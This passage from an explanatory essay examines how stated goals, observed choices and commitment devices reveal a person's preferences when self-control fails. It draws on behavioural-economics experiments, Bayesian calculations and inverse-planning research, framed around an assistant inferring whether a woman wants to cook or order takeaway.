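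Some experimental evidence supports this. People chose the larger, later reward more often when researchers pointed out that their current choice might predict their later ones, and more often still when their first choice bound them for the whole series. Ainslie calls the evidence suggestive and admits that a process in which people respond to their own predictions is hard to study.

Ainslie calls the lines between keeping the bargain and breaking it personal rules, such as "I don't order on weeknights." The woman can order without damaging the rule if she convinces herself that tonight is special, and this is how people rationalize. Holton's account ran into the same difficulty, since an unusually long day might be a good reason to order or an excuse. Ainslie doesn't identify the person with any one of the selves. Long-term interests prevail only when the bargain holds, so the woman's statement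 that morning partly reports what she wants and partly tries to hold her evening self to the bargain.

*The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* summarizes a dual-self model, proposed by the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, that is closer to the planner and the doer. A short-run self cares only about immediate payoffs and makes the final decision. A long-run self cares about the future and can change what the short-run self wants, but doing so takes effort. The long-run self has the planner's role, so it is natural to treat her preference as the person's own. But she may reasonably let the short-run self order noodles on an evening when stopping that self would take more effort than it was worth.

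*Neural and Behavioral Evidence for an Intrinsic Cost of Self-Control* supports the assumption that self-control is costly. In that study, people more inclined to avoid mental effort were also less effective at self-control. This fits the view that exerting control is itself costly better than the view that the only cost is the pleasure given up. It doesn't show that there are two selves, since the single self in Gul and Pesendorfer's model also incurs a cost when it resists temptation.

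### The long-run view

The conclusion that the woman is better off cooking requires an assumption from outside these models. With the present-bias numbers, the usual method is to set β to 1, which makes cooking worth 8 − 6 = +2. O'Donoghue and Rabin justify this by imagining a period 0, before any of the choices, in which the person has nothing to decide and weighs all later periods equally. They say they feel this is the natural perspective in most situations, but they don't derive it from the model, and they concede that welfare comparisons are problematic in principle when a person's preferences conflict over time.

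Without that assumption, the model doesn't determine which outcome is better. Cooking is worth +1.2 to the morning self and −1.2 to the evening self. One could call an outcome better only if all the selves agree, but then neither outcome would be better here. O'Donoghue and Rabin find this standard too strict because a single self can block what nearly all the others want. In the woman's case, only the self who has to cook objects. Before tonight she wants to cook tonight, and tomorrow she will wish she had. But it isn't obvious that the selves should vote, or that the one who does the work should have no more say than the others.

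The economist George Akerlof treated a person's long-run preferences as her true ones, and the extra weight she gives to immediate costs as a kind of illusion. Socrates held much the same view of immediate pleasures. But the same value of the present-bias parameter β would also describe someone who is under no illusion and just cares more about how she feels now than about how she will feel tomorrow. Both people would make the same choices, so their choices can't show which description is right.

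We also can't always tell from behavior which model is right. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, report that, in finite settings, their model can reproduce all the behavior of models with changing preferences. But the models differ on welfare. Removing the delivery app plainly makes the woman better off if she is a single self, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, whereas if she is a series of selves, it helps her morning self at the expense of her evening self.

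Some economists reject the search for a true preference. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, argues that welfare analysis shouldn't presuppose that people have one. Anyone who does set β to 1 assumes that an act caused by a failure of self-control is poor evidence of the person's endorsed goal. The woman could give a reason for that assumption herself if, like the man in the restaurant, she regards her evening preference as a bias, but her β would be 0.6 either way.

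## What do commitment devices show about a person's goals?

The economic models don't determine whether the woman's morning preference or her evening preference is her own, but sometimes she chooses between them herself. After breakfast she might delete the delivery app, or hand her brother $50 to keep if she orders takeaway before Sunday. Economists use the term "commitment device" for an arrangement that restricts or penalizes a person's own later choices. Setting one up is observed behavior, just as ordering takeaway is, but it supports her stated goal.

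### Ulysses and the mast

The usual example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song without steering his ship toward them. He had his sailors plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and tie him tighter if he begged to be let go. The philosopher Jon Elster built his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens* around the story. He defined binding oneself as carrying out one decision now to make it more likely that one will carry out another later, and he required that the first decision set off some process in the outside world. A resolution of the kind Holton describes doesn't qualify, since it changes only what the person intends. An assistant can detect that the woman's app is gone, but it can't observe whether she has made a resolution.

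The economist Thomas Schelling collected modern examples, including one from a Denver clinic that treated cocaine addiction. A patient could write a letter confessing to drug use and leave it with the clinic, which would post it if he failed a random test. A doctor, for instance, would address the letter to his licensing board.

Anybody can say he wants to quit, but someone who only wanted to appear to be quitting would have a strong reason not to write that letter. Commitment devices also pose a problem for anyone who relies on revealed preference. If the woman's order shows that she prefers noodles to cooking, then deleting the app shows that she prefers not to have the choice.

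The later act is also weaker evidence of what a person wants if the person predicted it. When Ulysses begs for release, his sailors learn little about what he wants, because he told them he would beg. If the woman deletes the app because she expects to crave noodles at half past seven, and then reinstalls it at that time, the assistant mostly learns that she predicted her cravings correctly.

### Locked savings and paid sobriety

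In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) tested whether bank customers would choose to restrict access to their own savings. Working with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao, they offered 710 current and former clients a new account that barred withdrawals until the client reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Of these clients, 202 (28.4%) opened the account, even though it paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one. After a year, average balances had risen by 81 percentage points more in the group assigned to receive the offer than in the control group, a difference of 411 pesos, or about $8.

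Present bias partly predicted who opened the accounts. Before the offer, Ashraf and colleagues had asked clients to choose between hypothetical sums of money at different dates. Women who were more impatient about a delay starting now than about an equal delay starting later, a sign of present bias, were significantly more likely to open an account. Men showed a similar pattern, but it was too weak to rule out chance.

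However, a lock on savings also keeps other people from spending the money. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that married women with little bargaining power spent 1,457 pesos more on durable goods, such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances, when they were offered such an account in their own name. If a woman locks up her savings so that her husband can't spend them, she shows that she wants to save but not that she lacks self-control, so her lock is no reason to blame her other spending on weakness of will.

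Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, measured how much people would pay for a commitment. He recruited 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, who earned about 300 rupees a day and reported drinking the equivalent of three to nine standard drinks daily. For three weeks, each man came to an office in the evening, took a breath test and received a payment. One group got 90 rupees whatever the result, and another got 120 rupees if sober and 60 if not. A third group tried the sobriety payments for three days and then chose, for a week at a time, between keeping them and taking a flat sum.

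What the choice shows depends on the flat sum. Against a flat 90 rupees, a driver who expected to be sober more than half the time would earn more from the sobriety payments, so he might choose them just for the money. Against a flat 120 rupees, the sobriety payments could never earn him more, and he would lose 60 rupees each time he arrived drunk. About half the men still chose them. Against a flat 150 rupees, he would give up 30 rupees a day, about a tenth of his income, even if he always arrived sober. About a third still chose them. Few other experiments have found people so willing to pay. Schilbach cites a study of work tasks in which more than half the participants accepted a restriction on their later choices when it was free, but only 9% did when it cost 25 cents.

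The sobriety payments raised the share of men who arrived sober by 13 percentage points, or about a third. But the men drank almost as much overall as before, mostly because they moved their drinking to later in the day. Their choices show that they wanted to make drinking before the evening visit expensive, but not that they wanted to drink less overall. Some may have wanted that too and found that the payments didn't help. If the woman blocks the delivery app on weeknights and then orders a large dinner on Saturday, she may have got what she wanted, and an assistant would be going beyond the evidence if it inferred that she wanted to eat less takeaway in general.

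The experiment also gives some evidence that the men's problem was self-control. Half of them had savings accounts at the office from which they couldn't withdraw until the study ended. The lock and the sobriety payments each raised savings, but the two together raised them no more than either did alone. One would expect this if drinking made the men worse at saving and the lock made up for it.

### Limits on phone use

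Phones resemble the takeaway case more closely, since people can meet the temptation and set up a defense against it on the same device. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants found especially tempting.

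They let a random group of participants set a daily time limit on each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and participants usually could not override it immediately. Someone in the middle of scrolling therefore usually couldn't lift the limit for that evening, so the limits reflect how much people wanted to use their phones on later days. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set ones that constrained their use and kept using them into the last weeks of the experiment. Over 12 weeks, access to the limits cut use of the six kinds of app by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

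The researchers separately offered a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes a day less while the payments lasted. Their use stayed lower afterwards, by 19 minutes a day in the next three weeks and 12 in the three weeks after that, which suggests that using the apps is partly a habit. When choosing between this bonus and a fixed payment, 24% of participants said they valued the bonus more because they wanted to give themselves a reason to cut down.

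From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, counting the browsers and YouTube as social media. The estimate comes from a model of how much people would use the apps in the long run if they had no self-control problems. In this model, a person has a self-control problem if she uses the apps more today than she would have chosen in advance.

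The researchers assume that the limits removed self-control problems completely, so the 22 minutes a day is the whole immediate effect of those problems. They consider this conservative, because the full effect would be larger if the limits removed only part of the problem. The model then adds habit formation. A person who uses Instagram less today wants it a little less tomorrow, so the reductions build until her use settles at a lower level. In the main version of the model, that level is 48 minutes a day below her baseline, a 31% reduction.

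More than half of the 48 minutes therefore depends on how the model represents habit. The model's assumptions include linear demand and an effect of past use that fades by a constant proportion each period. Most of the alternative assumptions that the researchers tried gave larger effects. They warn that the participants had chosen to join a study of this kind, that the pandemic had just begun, and that the surveys guided people in setting limits to match their ideal screen time. They expect that the limits would have had a smaller effect without that guidance. The guidance could also have influenced what some people thought their goals were.

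The 31% figure also depends on treating the advance choice as the right one, which the present-bias model doesn't establish by itself. Without that assumption, the figure measures only how far people's earlier and later preferences disagree, and doesn't show that any of their scrolling was a mistake.

### People who agree to opposite commitments

If people took commitments only to control themselves, nobody would commit to doing both more and less of the same thing. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered both kinds of commitment to 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. In one question, members chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second option can't pay more than the first, so its only attraction is the pressure to exercise. This kind of contract attracted 64% of members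 when the target was 8 visits, 49% when it was 12 and 32% when it was 16. It also increased attendance. Among members who wanted the 12-visit contract, those randomly assigned to it made about 3.5 more visits.

The researchers also asked members to choose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 paid only if they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% committed to fewer visits. Nearly half of those who committed to a minimum number of visits also committed to staying below that same number. A person can't sensibly want to bind herself to both at least 12 visits and at most 11.

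Carelessness doesn't explain this well, since only 3.5% of the members failed an attention check. Members who expected to go often were more likely to take the contracts for more visits and less likely to take those for fewer, so members hadn't simply misread one contract as the other.

Carrera and colleagues think that many people are unsure what such a contract is worth to them and make errors in both directions. Even if the errors are symmetrical, they inflate demand for anything that few people want. Suppose 5% of people want a contract, and 10% of people choose the wrong option. Then 4.5% of people take the contract because they want it and 9.5% take it by mistake, so only about a third of the takers want it. The people most prone to errors will tend to accept both kinds of contract, which fits the finding that members who accepted one kind were more likely to accept the other.

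Some people may also accept a commitment device because they like to agree, feel pressure to, or assume that researchers wouldn't offer something worthless. An assistant that offers to block the delivery app could easily get a yes for the same reasons.

The researchers separately measured whether members wanted to change their own behavior. Suppose a member expects to go eight times and is offered an extra dollar per visit. If she cares only about the money, the offer is worth about $8 to her. If she would give up $10 for it, the other $2 is roughly what she would pay for the push to go more often. By this measure, members on average wanted to go more, and valued each additional visit at $1.78 beyond what they would earn from it. But the measure hardly predicted who took the contracts. Members who scored one standard deviation higher on it were only about 3 percentage points more likely to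 take one.

Members also overestimated how often they would go to the gym. Without any payment, they expected to go 11.5 times in four weeks but went 7.2 times. The researchers showed some members a graph of their own past visits and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. These members then put a higher value on changing their behavior but were less likely to take a contract for more visits. A member who is likely to skip the gym even with $80 at stake will probably lose the money if she signs, and the better she knows herself, the less attractive the contract looks. People who might have to miss visits for good reasons have even less reason to sign. So a member who refuses a contract may want to exercise and know her weakness well.

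The gym study by Carrera and colleagues undermines some of the other studies more than others. Allcott and colleagues point out that the gym members chose only once, about an unfamiliar contract, whereas participants in the phone experiment set limits repeatedly and kept them for weeks. People who used the phone limits also tended to show other signs of thinking they had a self-control problem, unlike those who took up the gym contract. Carrera and colleagues acknowledge that people may choose more carefully when the stakes are larger, as they were for the rickshaw drivers.

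### Penalties that are too small

A person may want a commitment for the right reason and still pick one that doesn't work. In the earlier present-bias example, the woman's β was 0.6, and in the evening cooking was worth −1.2 to her and ordering 0. Suppose she agrees in the morning to pay an immediate penalty if she orders. She will cook only if the penalty exceeds 1.2.

If she is partly naive and believes that her β is 0.7, she predicts that cooking will be worth −0.4 in the evening, so she thinks a penalty of 0.5 will be enough. That evening, cooking is worth −1.2 and ordering with the penalty is worth −0.5. She orders the same noodles she would have ordered without the commitment, and she also pays the penalty. If she had known her β, she would have needed a penalty more than twice as large. She might well have refused it, because she would also have to pay it on an evening when she was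 too ill to cook.

*When Commitment Fails* (John 2018) uses a model of this kind to explain the results of another savings experiment in the Philippines. The account required clients to make a fixed deposit every week or every two weeks. Clients who fell three deposits behind had to pay a penalty, which went to charity. They chose the size of the penalty, subject to a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos that depended on how much they wanted to save. Of the people offered the account, 27% opened one. The offer raised average savings at the bank by 429 pesos compared with a control group, about three times the effect of an account that only restricted withdrawals.

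Many clients did much worse than the average. Of the 114 people who took the account, 63 (55%) defaulted and lost about a day's wages, and more than half of the defaulters made no deposit after the opening one. The other 51 completed their plans. Small penalties look like a better explanation for the early defaults than bad luck, since 80% of clients had chosen the smallest penalty allowed. Emergencies should have hit clients throughout the period, and clients reported far too few of them to account for so many early defaults.

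John also found that present-biased people who reported stronger temptation were less likely to take the account, as one would expect if they realized that a small penalty wouldn't keep them saving. Her measures were rough, and she considers other explanations. For example, clients with little say over the household budget were more likely to default, so some may have stopped saving because someone at home objected.

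Other studies report similar failures. In an experiment that John describes, smokers could deposit money that they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% took the offer, and 66% of those who did failed the test. In the study by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, only six of the 62 clients who chose a target amount reached it within a year. By contrast, data-entry workers who agreed to lose half their daily pay if they missed a target met it 97% of the time. They had much more to lose than John's clients and had set modest targets.

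### Taken, refused and broken commitments

Suppose the woman's assistant offers to block the delivery app on weeknights, free of charge. Before the offer, it is 69% sure that she has the goal of cooking, as in the earlier estimate after one evening of noodles. The gym study gives a rough idea of how much her answer should change that estimate. About 31% of members accepted contracts to exercise less, which few of them can have wanted to do, so 31% might be the rate at which people accept a commitment they have no use for. The 49% acceptance rate for the 12-visit contract can stand in for the rate among people who do have the goal, since most people who join a gym presumably want to use it. On these figures, the assistant's confidence should rise to about 78% if she accepts the block and fall to about 62% if she refuses.

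Both changes are modest, and the assistant could learn more by making the test harder. If the woman gives up money for the block, as a third of the rickshaw drivers did, she is less likely to have agreed out of politeness. Her choice is also stronger evidence if she keeps renewing the block after living with it. Carrera and colleagues describe a study in which workers' contract choices matched their time inconsistency only after they had tried the contracts repeatedly. The assistant could also offer to lock her fridge at six. If she agreed to that too, it would learn very little from her agreement to block the app.

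Accepting the block also supports the claim that her orders come from a failure of self-control, because she has acted as though she expects one. A refusal is harder to interpret. Even if she wants to cook and expects her self-control to fail in the evenings, she may refuse because she wants to keep the app for times when she is ill, or because she knows she would find a way around the block. People who know themselves well sometimes have the best reasons to refuse, so the assistant shouldn't treat a refusal as an admission that she didn't mean what she said.

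If she takes the commitment and then breaks it, the first explanation to consider is that the commitment was too weak. More than half of John's clients broke theirs, and many of them probably wanted to save. If the woman orders on the first night, she probably misjudged herself that morning, but if she orders after a month of cooking, something in her life may have changed. If she was ill that evening, the order is almost no evidence about her goal.

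What she does next may be more informative. At the end of John's study, 65% of the clients who had completed their plans asked for the account again, compared with 29% of those who had defaulted. A defaulter who asks for the account again wants it even though she lost money on it, which is good evidence that she holds the goal. One who doesn't ask may have given up on saving, or may have learned only that this account doesn't help her. If the woman orders her noodles despite the penalty of 0.5 and next morning asks the assistant to raise it to 1.5, her order shows how strong the temptation is, and her request is a reason to think she still wants to cook.

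## How should words be weighed against actions when self-control can fail?

The woman's statement and her takeaway orders are both evidence about her goal, and Bayes' rule can combine them. It starts with how likely each goal seemed beforehand, then favors the goal that makes what she said and did more likely. To allow for weakness of will, an assistant has to treat her self-control as unknown too, because a woman who wants to cook will order more or less takeaway depending on how well she resists it.

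### The calculation

Let *g* be her goal and *w* the strength of her will. Then:

P(*g* | words, actions) ∝ P(*g*) × P(words | *g*) × Σ P(*w*) × P(actions | *g*, *w*)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the assistant calculates the right-hand side for each goal and rescales the results to add up to 1. The sum Σ runs over every level of willpower she might have, weighting each by its probability. The formula assumes that her words depend on her goal but not on her willpower, which is reasonable for something she says in the morning.

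Suppose her goal is either cooking or takeaway, and the assistant at first thinks them equally likely. If her goal is cooking, she says "cook" with probability 0.9. If it is takeaway, she still says "cook" with probability 0.3, because what people say doesn't only reflect their goals. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which compares what language models claim with how they choose, draws on the economic finding that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals and socially desirable answers. With these probabilities, hearing "cook" raises the assistant's confidence that her goal is cooking from 50% to 75%.

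She then orders takeaway three nights in a row. The probability of ordering on a given night is 0.9 for a woman whose goal is takeaway. If the assistant assumes it is only 0.1 for a woman who wants to cook, each order divides the odds that she wants to cook by nine. After three orders, those odds have gone from 3 to 1 in favor to 243 to 1 against, a probability of about 0.4%, so her statement has made almost no difference.

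Now suppose the assistant knows that she is weak-willed and will order with probability 0.8 even if she wants to cook. Each order then multiplies the odds of the cooking goal by only 8/9. After three orders, the probability of that goal is about 68%, not far below its level after she spoke.

Usually the assistant won't know how strong her will is. If it thinks weak and strong are equally likely, the probability that she orders takeaway three times when her goal is to cook is the average of 0.001 and 0.512, or about 0.26, compared with 0.73 when her goal is takeaway. After the three orders, the probability that her goal is to cook is about 51%, compared with 26% if she had said nothing.

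The result depends on the assistant treating her weakness as lasting. If it instead treated her weakness as a new coin toss each evening, she would order with probability 0.45 each time, independently, and the assistant would end up giving the cooking goal a probability of 27%. With a lasting weakness, the first order makes the second less surprising. Models that treat people's mistakes as random noise leave out this connection, so a repeated mistake soon looks like a preference.

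The probabilities are invented, but two of them are close to the 48% and 86% in the exercise figures. On a single evening, the probability of ordering takeaway averages 45% for a woman who wants to cook and is 90% for one who wants takeaway.

### Choices made far from the temptation

Suppose the assistant also learns that she placed a grocery order on Sunday for the following Thursday. A woman who wants to cook does this with probability 0.9 and one who wants takeaway with probability 0.1. The strength of her will makes no difference here, because on Sunday no noodles are within reach. The order multiplies the odds on cooking by nine:

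| Assumed self-control | After her statement and three takeaway orders | After one grocery order as well |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.4% | 4% |
| Unknown | 51% | 90% |
| Weak | 68% | 95% |

Suppose a woman says she wants to cook, places one grocery order, and eats takeaway noodles on three evenings. The order is stronger evidence that she wants to cook than her statement is, and if she is weak-willed, it is much stronger than the noodles are as evidence against it. Choices made away from temptation are the best evidence of a person's goals, because weak-willed and strong-willed people with the same goal tend to make the same choice. Her statement was also made away from temptation, but it cost her nothing, so a woman who wants takeaway is more likely to say she wants to cook than to pay for vegetables.

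In the first row, the assistant has ruled out weakness of will, so it has to treat the groceries as a fluke and stays almost sure that she wants takeaway.

Buying groceries is evidence that a woman wants to cook rather than order takeaway only if she would be less likely to buy them otherwise. If she always buys vegetables for her daughter's lunches, her order doesn't show which she wants. The commitment devices people choose for themselves also provide evidence of what they want.

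A long record of evenings is less reliable than it looks. Suppose the assistant knows that she is weak-willed, and she orders on twenty of thirty evenings and cooks on ten. If she cooks with probability 0.2 when she wants to cook and 0.1 when she wants takeaway, each dinner she cooks doubles the odds that she wants to cook. Counting the twenty orders as well, the month multiplies those odds by about 97. The record therefore strongly supports her statement, though anyone relying on revealed preference would have counted it heavily against her. But if a woman who wants takeaway cooks on 30% of evenings rather than 10%, perhaps because money is short, the same month divides the odds by four. Small errors in the assumed rates compound over thirty evenings, so an assistant that guesses the rates wrong will be confident in the wrong conclusion.

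### The donut-shop experiments

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a way to infer a person's goals and lapses of self-control together. It builds on inverse planning, which infers goals from how likely each goal would make the observed actions, given a model of how the person decides. Such models usually assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random errors. In the paper's example, someone smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behavior very well and still be wrong about what he values.

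The simulated person walks around a grid looking for somewhere to eat. She discounts rewards hyperbolically, dividing each by 1 + *k* × delay, and picks each step with a probability proportional to e^(*α* × expected utility). At *α* = 0 she walks at random, and as *α* grows she makes fewer errors. She can be naive or sophisticated about her later choices.

The grid has a vegetarian café and two donut stores, one slightly nearer to her starting point. Each place gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be pleasant at first and regrettable afterwards. Suppose a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −6 a step later, the café is worth 14 a step after arrival, and *k* is 1. The nearer store is three steps away and the farther one is four. The café is six steps away by a route that passes the farther store, or eight by a route that avoids it.

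At the start, the walker values the café by the short route at 14/8 = 1.75, the nearer store at 10/4 − 6/5 = 1.3, and the farther store at 1. If she is naive, she therefore sets out for the café by the short route. When she reaches the door of the farther store, a donut is worth 10 − 6/2 = 7 to her and the café, two steps further on, is worth only 14/4 = 3.5, so she goes in. A sophisticated walker foresees this, so she values the short route at only 1, which is what she would get from the farther store. She takes the long route to the café instead, because it is worth 14/10 = 1.4, more than the nearer store's 1.3.

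The naive walker's route is evidence of her naivety because it doesn't suit either goal. If she had wanted a donut, she would have gone to the nearer store, and if she had wanted the café and could resist donuts, she would have kept walking. Under the model, either she makes many random errors or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donuts, but not so much more that she could have walked past them. The equivalent in the takeaway case would be a woman who takes the vegetables out of the fridge, puts water on to boil, and then orders noodles.

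The researchers then gave the model three trips by the same person. She ended up at a donut store on two of them and took the detour to the café on the other. The model put the probability that she preferred the café at 0.59. A model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts and could explain the café trip only as random error. The detour matters so much because someone who simply preferred donuts would have had no reason to take it.

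Evans and colleagues had no real walker whose preferences they could check, so they compared the model's conclusions with people's. They showed the three trips to 50 people, and 27 of them (54%) thought she preferred the café. Their margin of 7 percentage points is about one standard error for a sample of this size. A 95% margin would be about twice as large, so the result is compatible with an even split. It still counts against the rule that people value most what they choose most often, since about half the participants did not follow it.

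In two other experiments, people explained a single trip. In one, 120 people had already seen the walker go to the café twice and knew that she had accurate information about the restaurants. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the naive route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the detour. In the other, 71 people saw one of the routes with no background and wrote their own explanations, which were more often based on false beliefs or ordinary preferences than on temptation. For example, one person wrote that the walker who ended up at the farther donut store didn't know there was a closer one.

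The model also ranked temptation lower in this case. Even a naive walker takes that route only if her preferences for donuts and the café fall within a narrow range, whereas someone who hasn't heard of the nearer store takes it under many combinations of preferences. Without background information, simpler explanations therefore often rank above weakness of will.

Agreement with human judges is a weak standard because people may misread each other, and the researchers list finding a better one as a priority. Their model also uses only actions as evidence. It could identify the woman as weak-willed from her half-prepared dinners and Sunday groceries, but the smoker in their example provides no such evidence. He smokes every day, and the main sign that he values something else is that he says he wants to quit.

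### Adding words to the model

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2023) combines words and actions as evidence. In its experiment, a human and a robot move around a maze to fetch one of four colored gems, and the human may begin by giving an instruction such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" An observer must infer which gem they want. The model multiplies the prior probability of each gem by the probability of the instruction and the probabilities of the moves. A language model, GPT-3, estimates how likely someone with a given plan would be to phrase the instruction that way.

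The researchers showed the same scenes to 120 people, half of whom also saw the instructions. The figures below are the average probabilities that people and the model gave to the correct gem:

| | Before any moves | Midway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with instructions | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People, without | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model, with instructions | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model, without | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

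The instruction helped most at the start and made almost no difference by the end, when the moves had made the intention clear. That is the right result for people who act on what they say. The model assumes that the speaker and the robot share a plan and carry it out with only random errors, so it treats words and actions as two signs of the same intention. Applied to the woman, such a model would behave like the assistant that assumed she was strong-willed, and three orders would override what she said. Even in the maze, the researchers noticed that the model could go wrong when the human stood idle for a few extra steps.

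Other work has relaxed one assumption at a time. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) infers goals from people's failed attempts and wrong turns by assuming that they plan only a short way ahead. The method doesn't use language, and planning a short way ahead isn't the same as giving in to temptation. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) does use language, but leaves out the systematic errors that Evans and colleagues modeled. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates what an agent values separately from how it turns those values into choices. Its subjects are language models rather than people, and the preferences they revealed in simple elicitation tasks did not consistently explain their behavior in strategic situations.

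Stated goals and observed behavior can be combined mathematically, as in the small example of the takeaway calculation. Getting the probabilities is harder, because not all of them can be estimated from behavior.

### What behavior leaves undetermined

Suppose an assistant knows exactly how the woman in the earlier example discounts the future. Her β is 0.6, and cooking was worth −1.2 to her in the evening. A second woman has the same β but finds cooking easier and gets less out of it. Her cost is 2.4 rather than 6 and her benefit is 2 rather than 8, so cooking is also worth −2.4 + 0.6 × 2 = −1.2 to her.

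The two women will order equally often, no matter how many evenings the assistant watches. But they differ when β is set to 1, which is how economists take the long-run view. Cooking is then worth +2 to the first woman and −0.4 to the second, so the first would do better to cook and the second to order.

Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this for inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers rewards from behavior. For naive and sophisticated people who make random errors, complete data would show how much better each option looks than the others to the person at the moment of each decision, but not which rewards lie behind those comparisons. In nearly every decision problem of limited length, any set of rewards that explains the person's behavior has an alternative that explains it equally well but recommends different choices to someone who discounts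 exponentially. The only exception is when the exponential discounter and the person discount the first step equally. Otherwise, the ambiguity remains even with unlimited data and knowledge of how the person discounts.

A grocery order could distinguish the two women, because on Sunday, cooking on Thursday is worth 0.6 × 2 = +1.2 to the first and 0.6 × −0.4 = −0.24 to the second. But this works only if planning doesn't change the effort or benefit of cooking for either woman. Under the theorem, rewards can differ from step to step, so a woman could enjoy cooking only when she had shopped for it in advance. Evans and colleagues could learn from three trips because they assumed that a donut was worth the same on every trip, which is sensible but doesn't come from the data.

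The difficulty is worse if the assistant doesn't know how the person decides. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a set of goals combined with a planner, which is whatever turns those goals into behavior, including all her biases. Even if an observer knew what she would do in every possible situation, any set of goals would fit her behavior, given a suitable planner. The woman may want noodles and be good at getting them, she may want to avoid noodles but always do the opposite of what she wants, or she may have no goals and just behave that way.

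Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't rule out the last two, however far-fetched they seem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Describing the perverse woman takes hardly any more code than describing the ordinary one, because the program only needs a minus sign in front of the goals and another in front of the planner. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest, since they require little more than a list of what she does. The account that people would find reasonable, in which she has human goals and human biases, probably takes much more code, although the paper argues for this without proving it. The proofs also assume a programming language in which operations like adding a minus sign are short.

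*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about this result, compares it with physics. If two physical theories make all the same predictions, no experiment will ever favor one over the other, and a physicist can use either. For an assistant, the choice matters, because two accounts of the woman can predict all the same actions but imply different answers about whether to help her cook.

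Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", by which they mean beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The takeaway calculation relies on many of them. It allows for the possibility that a woman wants to cook and can't resist noodles, but not that she wants noodles and can't resist chopping vegetables. Her behavior doesn't rule out the second possibility, but the assistant leaves it out because people know from experience which of the two foods is tempting.

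### Whether a statement breaks the tie

Asking the woman what she wants doesn't settle the matter, because speaking is also behavior. If she says she wants to cook, the perverse and goalless versions of her look even less plausible. But Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies even if the observer already knows everything she would say, since a planner could make her say "cook" when she wants noodles. Her statement favored cooking only because the assistant put its probability at 0.9 if she wanted to cook and 0.3 if she wanted takeaway. If those numbers were reversed, as they would be for someone who always says the opposite of what she means, the statement would favor takeaway just as strongly.

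So a statement does break the tie, but only if we assume that people mostly mean what they say. That assumption is fairly modest, and anyone who asks a friend what she wants for dinner relies on it. The first of the two women with a β of 0.6 would say in the morning that she wanted to cook, and the second wouldn't, so their statements distinguish them even though their evenings look identical.

A statement can also provide some evidence of how a person decides. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet. She may want the money and be judging her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him and be judging her chances from his confident manner. Her call fits both explanations, but anyone who could inspect her reasoning might be able to tell which is right. When the woman explains that she ordered food because she was exhausted and would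 rather have cooked, she gives the assistant an account of her reasoning. That account may be wrong, because people are often blind to their own biases.

Armstrong and Mindermann object to simply adopting a person's own view of how rational she is, because that view can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. In one study they cite, some people changed their minds about which choice in a puzzle was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. If the woman would have said "I deserve a break from cooking" had the assistant asked about her long day first, then her actual answer reflects both her goal and how the assistant questioned her.

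Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that asking people what they want helps to create their preferences. They point out that people favor a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. They also review evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preferences were weak. If this is right, the calculation is incomplete, because it treats the woman's goal as fixed before she speaks and unchanged by three evenings of noodles. She may have had no settled goal until the assistant asked, and eating the noodles may have begun to change it. The formula could allow *g* to change from day to day, but the assistant would then also need to know how likely each change was.

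Asking her again won't solve this. If the assistant counted every repetition as new evidence, it would triple the odds each time she said "cook", and after ten mornings they would have grown by a factor of about 59,000. But a woman who says it once because it sounds good will probably say it on the other nine mornings for the same reason. Her insincerity persists from day to day, as her weakness does, so ten statements provide little more evidence than one.

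### How weakness can explain too much

Once the assistant can blame an order on weakness of will, it may blame all of them. Suppose it can choose her rate of giving in after seeing what she did. If it picks 0.9, it treats her as equally likely to order whether she wants to cook or wants takeaway. Her orders are then no evidence of which she wants, and its confidence that she wants to cook stays at 75% however often she orders. If it picks 1, because she has never yet resisted, each order absurdly makes it more confident that she wants to cook. Its confidence rises to 80% after three orders and nearly 99% after thirty.

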